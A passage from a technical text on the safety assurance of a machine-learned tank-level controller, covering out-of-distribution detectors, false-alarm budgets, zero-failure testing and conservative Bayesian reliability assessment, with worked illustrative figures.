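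This position is compatible with most of Adelard's warning. A network's 99 per cent confidence figure is a property of its weights, not a measured frequency. If engineers find 3 errors in 600 comparable cases, they can use the upper bound on the error rate, 1.3 per cent, as a probability for as long as new cases resemble the counted ones. A raw score can still be useful for sorting cases into groups, provided the probability comes from counting errors.

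To justify that use on the tank, the owner would have to freeze the network and the wrapper, then test them on runs not used in training or calibration. The runs should be independent, come from the closed loop with the final safety margin, and include enough of each dangerous condition. If 299 cold starts produced no bad errors, the owner could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of bad errors in cold starts is below 1 per cent. Claiming a rate below 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 cold starts with no bad errors. Burton's lecture adds that someone must also justify the assumptions used to extrapolate from the test to the field, which a count of error-free runs cannot do.

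If high uncertainty is to trigger the fallback, the owner needs a different figure, the share of *dangerous* errors for which the estimate was high early enough to act on. To claim at 95 per cent confidence that the trigger catches at least nine out of ten, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. Dangerous errors should be rare in service, so the owner would probably have to create them in a simulator or by feeding in faulty sensor data. Those 29 would have to represent the errors that occur in real operation, including those caused by the frozen sensor.

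## Inputs unlike the training data

A frozen level sensor puts the tank's learned controller in a situation absent from its training records. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". Error rates measured in testing are a poor guide to how the controller will handle them. The owner can install a detector that switches control to the fallback when an input looks unfamiliar. But detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs and reject many ordinary ones, and on the tank both mistakes can cause demands.

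### How use departs from training

Inputs differ most obviously from the training data when they are of a new kind. Suppose the plant starts storing a liquid that foams, and the radar sensor measures the top of the foam instead of the surface of the liquid. The same reading now corresponds to a different liquid level, so the controller's old responses are wrong.

Familiar inputs can also become more or less frequent than they were in the training data. Suppose the controller makes a bad error in 0.1 per cent of ordinary decisions and 2 per cent of decisions during cold starts. If cold starts rise from 2 to 10 per cent of operation, the overall rate of bad errors roughly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29 per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes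 but the right output for each input does not. It calls a change in the categories or their meaning a semantic shift. A blurred road sign is an example of covariate shift and a newly introduced sign is an example of semantic shift, and a vehicle may need to respond differently to each.

Slow sensor drift is harder to notice, especially when a controller acts on the drifting sensor. If the level sensor reads one millimetre lower each month, the controller still keeps the reading at 3.0 metres. After two years the true level is 24 millimetres higher, but the readings look the same as they did in training. No analysis of those readings alone would reveal the drift, so someone has to compare the sensor with a second instrument.

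A learned controller can create its own unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a tank's training records come from the old controller, which kept the level between 2.9 and 3.1 metres. If the learned controller reacts slightly too slowly to a surge, the level may reach 3.2 metres, where it has no examples to follow. Its next output may be worse and push the level further from the recorded range. A test that replays old records would not show this, because in a replay the controller's outputs do not affect its next input.

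### Inside the operating domain but far from the data

The operating domain is a written range of conditions, and the training data may cover it badly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it but appears in only a few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that is well represented in the data. A check against the written domain would catch only the Chinese sign.

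The tank's operating domain might set ranges for five quantities: level, outflow, supply pressure, temperature and valve position. Dividing each range into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations. A year of one-minute records has about 526,000 entries, but because most come from routine running, the entries might cover only 3,000 of the combinations. The other 97,000 are still within the written domain. Some are physically impossible, but nobody can tell from the records which ones.

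Training data can also include inputs from outside the domain a system is designed for. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared a public set of 12,212 runway images with the written domain of a camera-based landing system. About 64 per cent of the images were inside that domain, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

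### How detectors work

A detector calculates a score for how familiar an input looks and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The cheapest scores come from the model's output. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and a common score is the largest of these:

s(x) = maxᶜ p(y = c | x)

If a sign reader gives its most likely sign a probability of only 0.4, the detector rejects the image. The tank's controller outputs a valve position instead of class probabilities, so the nearest equivalent to a low probability is disagreement between the networks in an ensemble.

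Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. They usually work on features, the numbers that a network's inner layers calculate from the input. The Mahalanobis distance *d* allows for features that normally vary together:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the vector of features for the new input, μ is their average in training and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the component has only a few inputs, engineers can apply the formula to them directly. For example, the tank's supply pressure and outflow might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is then about 2.1 when both are two standard deviations above average, but 8.9 when the pressure is two above and the outflow two below. A separate range check on each quantity would treat the two cases alike.

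*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on the inner layers. An image can look normal and produce a confident output without activating the features the network usually relies on for its estimate. The paper recommends discarding the output in that case.

A third group of detectors models the training data as a whole. Some estimate a probability density and reject inputs where it is low. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original. According to Hodge and colleagues, this works less well for inputs near the edge of the training data.

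SafeML compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data, using statistical distances such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Suppose the tank's outflow averages 10 litres a second with a standard deviation of 2, and the outflow meter starts reading 0.5 too high. If the readings are normally distributed, the gap between the curves is about 0.10. Chance alone produces a gap of at least about 1.63/√n in 1 per cent of batches of *n* independent readings, so the owner needs roughly 270 readings to notice the error, which takes 11 days at one reading an hour. That is fast enough to detect slow drift but too slow to detect a surge that lasts ten minutes.

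*Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that SafeML does not supply a threshold for these distances, and proposes ways to choose both the threshold and the number of samples. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML as a way to quantify uncertainty, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

Hodge and colleagues describe detectors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The detectors learn how the plant normally responds to each action and flag responses that differ. The tank's owner can check for abnormal responses without a learned detector, because the inflow and outflow determine how fast the level changes. With an inflow of 12 litres a second and an outflow of 8, the level should rise 24 millimetres in a minute. If the reading does not move, the sensor has probably frozen. The check would miss a frozen sensor while the two flows were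 equal, but would catch it soon after they diverged.

### How often detectors miss

Researchers usually report FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a safety engineer would call the accepted unfamiliar inputs misses. Another common figure, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

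A detector's miss rate depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector meant to flag images unlike the photographs in the CIFAR-100 collection missed only 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits but 60.1 per cent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes.

A stronger image network improves the detection of unfamiliar images on some test sets but not all. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on a large network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On NINCO, a carefully checked test set, the best detector missed 16.9 per cent of unfamiliar images, whereas the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* missed 60.9 per cent. But on 655 unfamiliar images found within ImageNet's validation set, even the best detector missed 65.0 per cent.

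An acceptance rate of 95 per cent is also too low for most control systems. With hourly checks on the tank, rejecting one ordinary input in 20 would cause 438 false alarms a year. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, gives results for a stricter setting. When a detector called GRAM rejected 5 per cent of familiar images, it missed 36 per cent of the unfamiliar images most like the training data. When it rejected only 1 per cent, it missed 55 per cent. It missed none of the most extreme images at either setting. A detector for a tank with five inputs could do much better than this image detector, but its owner would have to show that, and a 95 per cent detection rate is a generous assumption.

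### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Some of these misses have mathematical causes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that an algorithm that sees only familiar data cannot, in general, approach the best possible detector if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, however much data it gets, because the same input could then be either. In some settings, the algorithm fails even if the two never overlap.

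Any finite set of records has gaps, and the records alone cannot justify assuming that the plant behaves smoothly across the gaps. Two plants could produce identical records even though the same gap is harmless in one and dangerous in the other.

Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they are always more than some fixed distance from familiar ones, or if the two do not overlap and the probability density of either is smooth enough. It may be impossible to say in advance how many records will be enough, unless the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size.

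The tank's inputs lie within known ranges, so the owner could in principle collect enough records. But if the fixed distance were a tenth of each range, dividing the ranges into tenths would give 100,000 combinations, and a detector might need records from nearly all of the physically possible ones. Each further input would multiply the number of combinations by ten. A camera image has far too many inputs for this approach.

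A particular plant could still have a good detector, because these theorems consider every distribution within a broad class, and a real tank obeys physical laws that exclude most of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms. The tank's owner therefore has to state how dangerous conditions would differ from recorded ones, using engineers' knowledge as well as the records.

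### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs are misconceived, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and these may not reveal a new one. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on output scores missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average.

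They also criticise two alternatives, ensembles and density estimates. As an ensemble gets more training data, its networks agree more closely, even on inputs unlike any they were trained on, so disagreement becomes a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar input. Density estimates can fail even when they are accurate. Suppose familiar inputs are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar inputs assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although an input of 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Telling them apart requires some information about the unfamiliar inputs.

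This argument's point about learned features applies less to the tank, because a detector there can use the measured pressure and flows directly. But its point about ensembles does apply, so more records of normal operation may not make the ensemble a better alarm.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal for a monitor. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so they would judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it discards. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a trained classifier often gets some of its own training inputs wrong. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar to it but has no bearing on whether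 it will hit anything.

In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, a network had to locate the runway in 2,212 simulated images and made an error in 20.2 per cent of them. The researchers added three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values were in the range seen when it was right. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

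| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Rejecting images at random would catch errors in proportion to the number rejected. The first two monitors hardly did better than random rejection, while the third did about twice as well. All three together wrongly rejected 31 per cent of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted was still 17.7 per cent. Dario and colleagues chose a simple image monitor to illustrate the principle, so better ones may exist. They conclude, however, that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

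The monitor of image properties did better in the second test. With the strongest added noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The image monitor rejected all of them, whereas the internal monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors because the noise disturbed the internal values it depends on. In the thickest fog, however, the image monitor rejected about 95 per cent of images even though the network handled 71 per cent of them correctly. An owner may therefore need both kinds of monitor, and the false alarms from each add up.

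### SafeML in a vehicle platoon

A detector's alarm is useful only if the rest of the system responds sensibly. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) combined SafeML with a Bayesian network, a model of linked variables used to calculate how evidence about some of them changes the probabilities of others. They simulated a platoon of automated vehicles closely following a human-driven leader, with a neural network reading speed-limit signs for the followers.

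The system worked in four steps:

1. The neural network, trained on a German collection of over 50,000 images, classified the sign.
2. SafeML compared the image's pixel values with those of training images of the *predicted* sign, because the true sign would be unknown on the road.
3. If chance would produce so large a difference less than 1 per cent of the time in any of the three colour channels, SafeML marked the reading as unreliable.
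4. The Bayesian network combined this result with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. It then gave a probability for each of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component.

Without SafeML, the Bayesian network gave the fully safe state a probability of 42 per cent and the critical state 4 per cent whenever the speed was within the limit the neural network had read, even if that reading was wrong. With a warning from SafeML at 40 kilometres an hour, the probability of the critical state rose to 54 per cent and that of the fully safe state fell to 2 per cent, although the speed and distance looked normal. The vehicle would then fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

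This shows that a warning can pass through a system-level model and change what the vehicle does. The study does not give a detection rate, because the researchers concentrated on misread signs and reported only a few scenarios. It also does not compare the 54 per cent with how often the component failed after a warning. SafeML missed some errors as well.

The false alarms may be the larger problem. In two of the eight scenarios with a warning, the neural network had read the sign correctly. One image usually has a narrower range of pixel values than a large set of training images, so this kind of test may well reject many good images. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider false alarms non-disruptive because the fallback is safe. That is reasonable for an occasional alarm in a simulation, but a real handover always carries some risk.

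### False alarms can use up the safety budget

Suppose the tank has two unfamiliar episodes a year, such as a frozen sensor or a new liquid. The detector catches 95 per cent of them, and each one it misses has a 50 per cent chance of causing a demand. The chance is this high because a false level reading can also mislead the switch at 3.93 metres. The misses add

2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 demands a year

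The detector checks the inputs once an hour and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of checks. Each false alarm hands control to the old controller. The handover has a 0.001 chance of causing a demand, perhaps because the old controller starts from a valve position that it would not have chosen and overcorrects. The false alarms add

8,760 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.088 demands a year

The total is about 0.138, which exceeds the budget of 0.1 before counting stuck valves or any other cause. False alarms account for nearly two-thirds of it. Without the detector, unfamiliar episodes would cause one demand a year, so the detector makes the tank about seven times safer in this respect. But the owner still cannot claim the learned controller is no less safe than the old one.

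Moving the threshold may not help. Given GRAM's results on the hardest images, there would be about 0.63 demands a year at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and about 0.80 at 5 per cent.

Hourly checks are also too slow for some episodes, since the level can rise from the set point to the trip point in 500 seconds. If the detector checked every minute with the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, false alarms would add more than five demands a year. To keep their contribution at 0.088 demands a year, the rate would have to fall to one in 6,000 checks. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, and a run may cause only one handover, so the owner should count handovers instead of alarms.

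### Relying less on the detector

The owner can reduce the number of unfamiliar episodes by narrowing the operating domain. The old controller could run the tank during cold starts and changes of liquid. Operators can plan for these, so each handover would happen at a quiet moment. Adelard notes that developers could even restrict an AI to inputs they have tested, but the AI would then lose much of its benefit, which comes from handling cases between and beyond the examples.

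Another way to reduce them is to condition the inputs or the surroundings. Adelard's example is increasing the contrast of images taken in poor light. On the tank, a heater could keep the liquid's viscosity within the recorded range, and a small vessel upstream could smooth out surges. The owner would then have to consider what happens when the heater fails.

A gentler fallback reduces the harm from false alarms. The old controller can follow the valve position while on standby, so that the valve does not jump at handover. For a weak alarm, the system could lower the set point from 3.0 to 2.8 metres and leave the learned controller in charge. It would take about 30,000 handovers to show, by counting demands, that a handover has less than a 0.0001 chance of causing a demand. It would be more practical to measure how far the level rises after each handover and show that it stays well below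 4.0 metres.

Training for robustness makes a missed episode less likely to end in a demand. Engineers could run the tank at 3.2 to 3.6 metres under supervision and add the recoveries to the training data, along with simulated sensor faults. Adelard favours making the AI more robust over relying on detection. It warns that broader training data may reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions, though the model should cope better with drift. Training for detection can make a model less robust. Li and colleagues trained an image network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar pictures, and its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by over 10 per cent.

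The table shows what these changes could do for the tank, again with invented figures.

| Change | Demands a year from misses | Demands a year from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Detector alone | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.138 |
| One unfamiliar episode a year instead of two | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.113 |
| 20% chance of a demand after a miss instead of 50% | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
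| Chance of a demand per handover cut to 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| Last three changes together | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Only the gentler fallback brings the total within the budget on its own. Engineers can also test it on ordinary days, without waiting for an unfamiliar episode.

### How much credit a detector deserves

The owner can measure the false-alarm rate within a year, because ordinary operation provides 8,760 hourly checks. At two unfamiliar episodes a year, however, the owner would need about 30 years to observe the 59 detections in a row that support a 95 per cent detection rate at 95 per cent confidence. The owner therefore has to stage test episodes, as with the uncertainty trigger.

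The evidence required depends on how much the safety case relies on the detector. With the original figures, the budget left after false alarms allows only 0.012 demands a year from misses, so the detector would have to catch about 98.8 per cent of episodes, which would take roughly 240 successes in a row to demonstrate. With all three changes, it would have to catch only 54 per cent, which five successes in a row would support. Both calculations let the detector use the entire budget, so a real case would need somewhat more evidence.

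Such tests cover only the kinds of episode that somebody thought of. The safety case can include a measured detection rate for each listed condition, such as a frozen level sensor, but should not include one for conditions that nobody foresaw. The total is over budget without the three changes, even if every episode is of a listed kind. With all three, it would stay within 0.1 even if the detector missed every unforeseen episode, as long as these were no more than about four in ten of all episodes. The plant's log of past surprises would give some indication of the true share.

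Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the detector's requirement as two measurable rates, one for detection and one for false alarms. For the tank, the owner should add a time limit, because a complex detector can be slow. The detector might be required to catch at least 90 per cent of frozen-sensor events within two minutes, with no more than ten false handovers a year. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

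A reviewer can give more credit to a conventional check, such as comparing the level reading with the measured flows, than to a learned detector, because the reviewer can work out which faults the check will catch. SafeML is better suited to warning of drift, so that someone recalibrates a meter or considers retraining. The owner then need not count it as protection. Adelard's advice implies that the hazard analysis should also trace what happens when a learned detector misses an unusual input.

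## Estimating the failure rate of a learned component

The tank's owner has to show that the learned controller places no more than about 0.1 demands a year on the trip. To count failures, the owner must first define them. If the controller opens the valve to 52 per cent when 50 would have been better, its output is wrong, but it can correct the error a second later and the level hardly moves. Counting every such output would produce thousands of failures a day that have little to do with overfilling.

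A more useful definition of a component failure is an episode in which the component's outputs break a stated safety requirement and other equipment has to prevent the harm. For the tank, a failure occurs when the learned controller's valve positions bring the level to 3.93 metres, where the switch takes over. The trip is needed only if the switch or the fallback then also fails. The owner should log both controller failures and demands on the trip, because controller failures will be more frequent and will reveal a poor controller sooner.

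Errors also differ in their consequences. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) gives the example of a traffic-light classifier, where mistaking red for green is dangerous and mistaking green for red mostly causes delay. An assessor who counts both kinds of error together could report a low error rate for a classifier whose few errors are nearly all dangerous.

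### From errors per image to failures per episode

Developers of image networks usually report errors per image, whereas safety targets apply to a flight, an hour or a demand. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The network examines 12 images in the time available for a warning, and the system confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough of them. Under the safety assessment, missed signs may disable the warning on at most 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight.

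Suppose that confirmation takes six detections and that the network misses the sign in 12 per cent of images (both figures are invented). If the misses were independent, the system would lose a sign only when the network missed it in at least seven of the 12 images. The probability of that is about 0.00016, which meets the target.

But successive images show almost the same scene, so if glare from low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose one approach in 1,000 has such glare, and the network then misses the sign in 90 per cent of images. The average miss rate rises only from 12 to 12.08 per cent, but the system now loses about 1.2 signs in 1,000, nearly six times the target. If the network always missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system would lose 12 per cent of signs.

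Correlation between errors can also lower the failure rate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains when this happens for AI agents that carry out security tasks in many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, 63 per cent of tasks fail. If they always occur together, only 1 per cent fail, although the average number of errors is the same. Correlation has the opposite effect on a pair of redundant channels, because it makes them more likely to fail together.

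The tank behaves more like the redundant pair, because only a long run of errors can bring the level to the trip point. The owner therefore can't convert an error rate per second into a demand rate without knowing how the errors cluster, so it is better to count whole episodes.

### Drawing tests from the operational profile

A frozen network's failures have a probability only because its inputs vary. Pai and Dong and colleagues both define the failure probability this way:

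P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile, which can differ between plants, so the same network can have a different failure probability in each.

Testers have to draw their cases from this profile or correct for the difference. Suppose again that the tank's controller makes a bad error in 0.1 per cent of ordinary decisions and 2 per cent of decisions during cold starts, and that cold starts are 2 per cent of operation. If the testers give half of their cases to cold starts, the raw error rate is 1.05 per cent. Weighting each condition by its share of operation gives the right figure:

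0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 0.14%

Testing rare conditions heavily and then reweighting the results to match actual use is a good plan, because it supplies evidence where failures are likely. Testing a condition much less than its share of use is risky. Suppose a condition makes up 10 per cent of use but only 10 of 1,000 tests, and the component passes all ten. At 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 26 per cent, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

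For a controller, the profile also has to include sequences of events. A surge just after a cold start may be harder to handle than either event alone, and a test set of isolated moments would not contain that sequence.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands. It handles *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the run has to be long enough that a component with a pfd of *p* would survive it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

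(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For the tank's trip, with a pfd of 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 demands without a failure. The tank has only one real demand in ten years, so testers would have to simulate the demands.

A component that runs continuously has a failure rate *r* instead, and it survives a time *T* without a failure with probability e^(−rT). The same reasoning gives T ≥ 3/r. For 0.1 demands a year, that is 30 plant-years without a demand. (At the lowest rates in the standards, such as 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, it would be three billion hours, and the owner would need other kinds of evidence.)

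A learned controller exactly as good as the old one would nearly always fail this test. At 0.1 demands a year, it would place an average of three demands on the trip in 30 plant-years, and the chance of none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. The test is designed to give a controller at the limit only this 5 per cent chance of passing. A controller with half the old demand rate would pass 22 per cent of the time. To pass 80 per cent of the time, a controller would need about one-thirteenth of the old rate.

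The owner can give a good controller a better chance by running a longer test and allowing some demands. If the test allows *k* failures in *n* demands, the condition becomes

sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing *i* demands out of *n*. For a pfd of 0.001, one permitted failure raises the requirement from 2,995 demands to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. The table gives the equivalent for the tank's limit of 0.1 demands a year.

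| Demands allowed | Plant-years needed | Chance that a controller with half the old rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 48 | 31% |
| 2 | 63 | 39% |
| 5 | 106 | 56% |
| 10 | 170 | 76% |

The owner has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose an owner aims for 30 years without a demand, sees one, and extends the test to 48 years. A controller at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. Each further extension raises it again.

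### Why a convenient prior can decide the answer

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a controller with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular controller meets the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the test, and updates it using the test results.

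When there are few failures, the shape of the prior can matter more than the results. The table shows three priors from the gamma family, which statisticians often use for failure rates because the arithmetic is easy. All three have an average of 0.1 demands a year.

| Shape of the prior | Chance that the rate is at most 0.1, before testing | The same chance after 10 plant-years without a demand |
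|---|---|---|
| A hump that peaks at 0.05 a year | 59% | 80% |
| Highest at zero, then a steady decline | 63% | 86% |
| Mostly very close to zero, with a long tail | 83% | 98% |

If an owner needs 95 per cent, the same evidence is enough with the last prior but not with the other two. Few assessors could explain why their beliefs have one of these shapes and not another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that anyone who has to supply a complete prior will probably add assumptions that the evidence does not support. Data from hundreds of failures would outweigh those assumptions, but a safety-critical component should not fail that often.

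### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence can justify. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result. Zhao and colleagues apply it to automated vehicles, starting from two beliefs about the unknown probability of a fatal accident per mile:

- With confidence θ, the probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
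- It is certainly no lower than some tiny floor, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

The assessor wants to claim that the probability is at most *p*, a weaker claim than the goal. Suppose the vehicles have driven *n* miles with *k* fatal accidents. The record has a likelihood of L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ if the true probability is *x*. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the lowest confidence that any permitted prior allows:

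confidence in p = θ L(x₁) / [θ L(x₁) + (1 − θ) L(x₃)]

The proof shows where the worst prior puts its probability:

1. Within each of three ranges (up to ε, from ε to *p*, and above *p*), a prior has the same effect as one that puts all of that range's probability on a single point.
2. Any probability between ε and *p* would support the claim, so the worst prior has none there. All of the doubt, 1 − θ, goes above *p*.
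3. The point x₁, between the floor and ε, makes the record as unlikely as possible. The point x₃, at *p* or above, makes it as likely as possible.

With no accidents, x₁ is ε and x₃ is effectively *p*, so the vehicle either just meets the goal or just misses the claim.

In the paper's example, human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a company aims to build a vehicle that is 100 times safer. Before road testing, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the company has succeeded. To be 95 per cent confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, whereas the ordinary zero-failure rule requires 275 million. The assessor needs fewer miles because the odds in favour start at 9 to 1 and only have to reach 19 to 1. An assessor who begins with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the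 ordinary rule requires.

For the tank, suppose the goal is 0.02 demands a year and the owner is 80 per cent confident of having met it. Supporting the claim of 0.1 then takes 19.5 plant-years without a demand. At 50 per cent initial confidence it takes 37. The method needs less testing than the 30-year rule only if the initial confidence is above about 63 per cent, so the owner has to defend that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on verification of the simple safety subsystems, and on how often similar developments met their goals. The tank's switch is simple enough for the second kind of evidence. (An assessor might also start from a belief that the new system is no worse than the old, which needs a different theorem.)

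A failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. Suppose the floor for the tank is 0.001 demands a year. If one demand occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 19.5 plant-years to 62, whereas under the ordinary rule it rises from 30 to 48. The 80 per cent belief covers every rate from 0.001 to 0.02. The worst prior puts the whole belief at 0.001, where a demand is very unlikely, so a single demand greatly weakens it. With a floor of 0.0001, one demand would raise the requirement to 85 plant-years, so an owner needs to choose the floor carefully.

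The same thing happens with vehicles. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths, compared with 6.4 billion for a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior. The method may be more pessimistic than necessary, and a justified belief about death rates below the goal would make it less so. It also can't support a claim of a rate below the goal, however long the vehicle drives without an accident, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

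A prior that is pessimistic for one claim may be optimistic for another. The worst prior for the claim "the rate is at most *p*" places the assessor's doubt at rates just above *p*, whereas the worst prior for the *expected* rate places it at a rate that depends on the length of the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other always makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing. The assessor may state beliefs about any number of ranges of the failure rate, and the test record may include failures. As the ranges become narrower, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

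### Tests that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each test is independent of the others, or that failures arrive at random. If a fault affects a whole region of inputs and the inputs change slowly, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this with two parameters. One is the pfd, *x*. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows directly after a failure. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. In general, the probability of *n* successes in a row is

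(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose that the pfd is 0.001 and that λ is 0.9, so failures come in clusters of ten on average. The software then has a 74 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests, compared with 5 per cent if the tests were independent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 29,900 tests. If λ is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so its probability of passing them all is 0.999 however many tests are run.

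An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about it. The assessor supplies a complete prior for the pfd, a probability that the tests are positively correlated, and a probability that they are negatively correlated. The theorem gives the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. In their example, the target pfd is 0.0001, the figure for Sizewell B's hard-wired secondary system, and each kind of correlation has a probability of 5 per cent. At first, the conservative confidence grows with the number of successful tests, much as it does under independence. It then peaks and falls towards zero, while the confidence calculated by assuming independence approaches certainty.

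A long enough run of tests without a failure can reduce confidence in the software, because correlation between the tests becomes a better explanation for the run than good software. If the tests are independent, software with a pfd of 0.00005, which meets the target, has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 100,000 of them. If the tests are completely correlated, software with a pfd of 0.0002, which misses the target, has a 99.98 per cent chance of passing them all.

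The fall to zero depends partly on Salako and Zhao's smooth prior for the pfd, which gives no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. Their preliminary results suggest that the result agrees much better with the ordinary calculation when the assessor can justify some belief that there are no faults, as might be possible for the tank's switch but not for its neural network. Doubt about negative correlation makes no noticeable difference. The model cannot represent correlations that come and go with the seasons.

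After a very long run with no failures, the assessor should check the test itself, because the cases may have been too easy or the program that marks the results may have missed failures. The tank's owner also has to consider how many independent tests the plant-years contain. Ten tanks on one supply line get the same surges on the same days, so running all ten for a year may provide much less evidence than ten independent plant-years.

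### Dividing the input space into small cells

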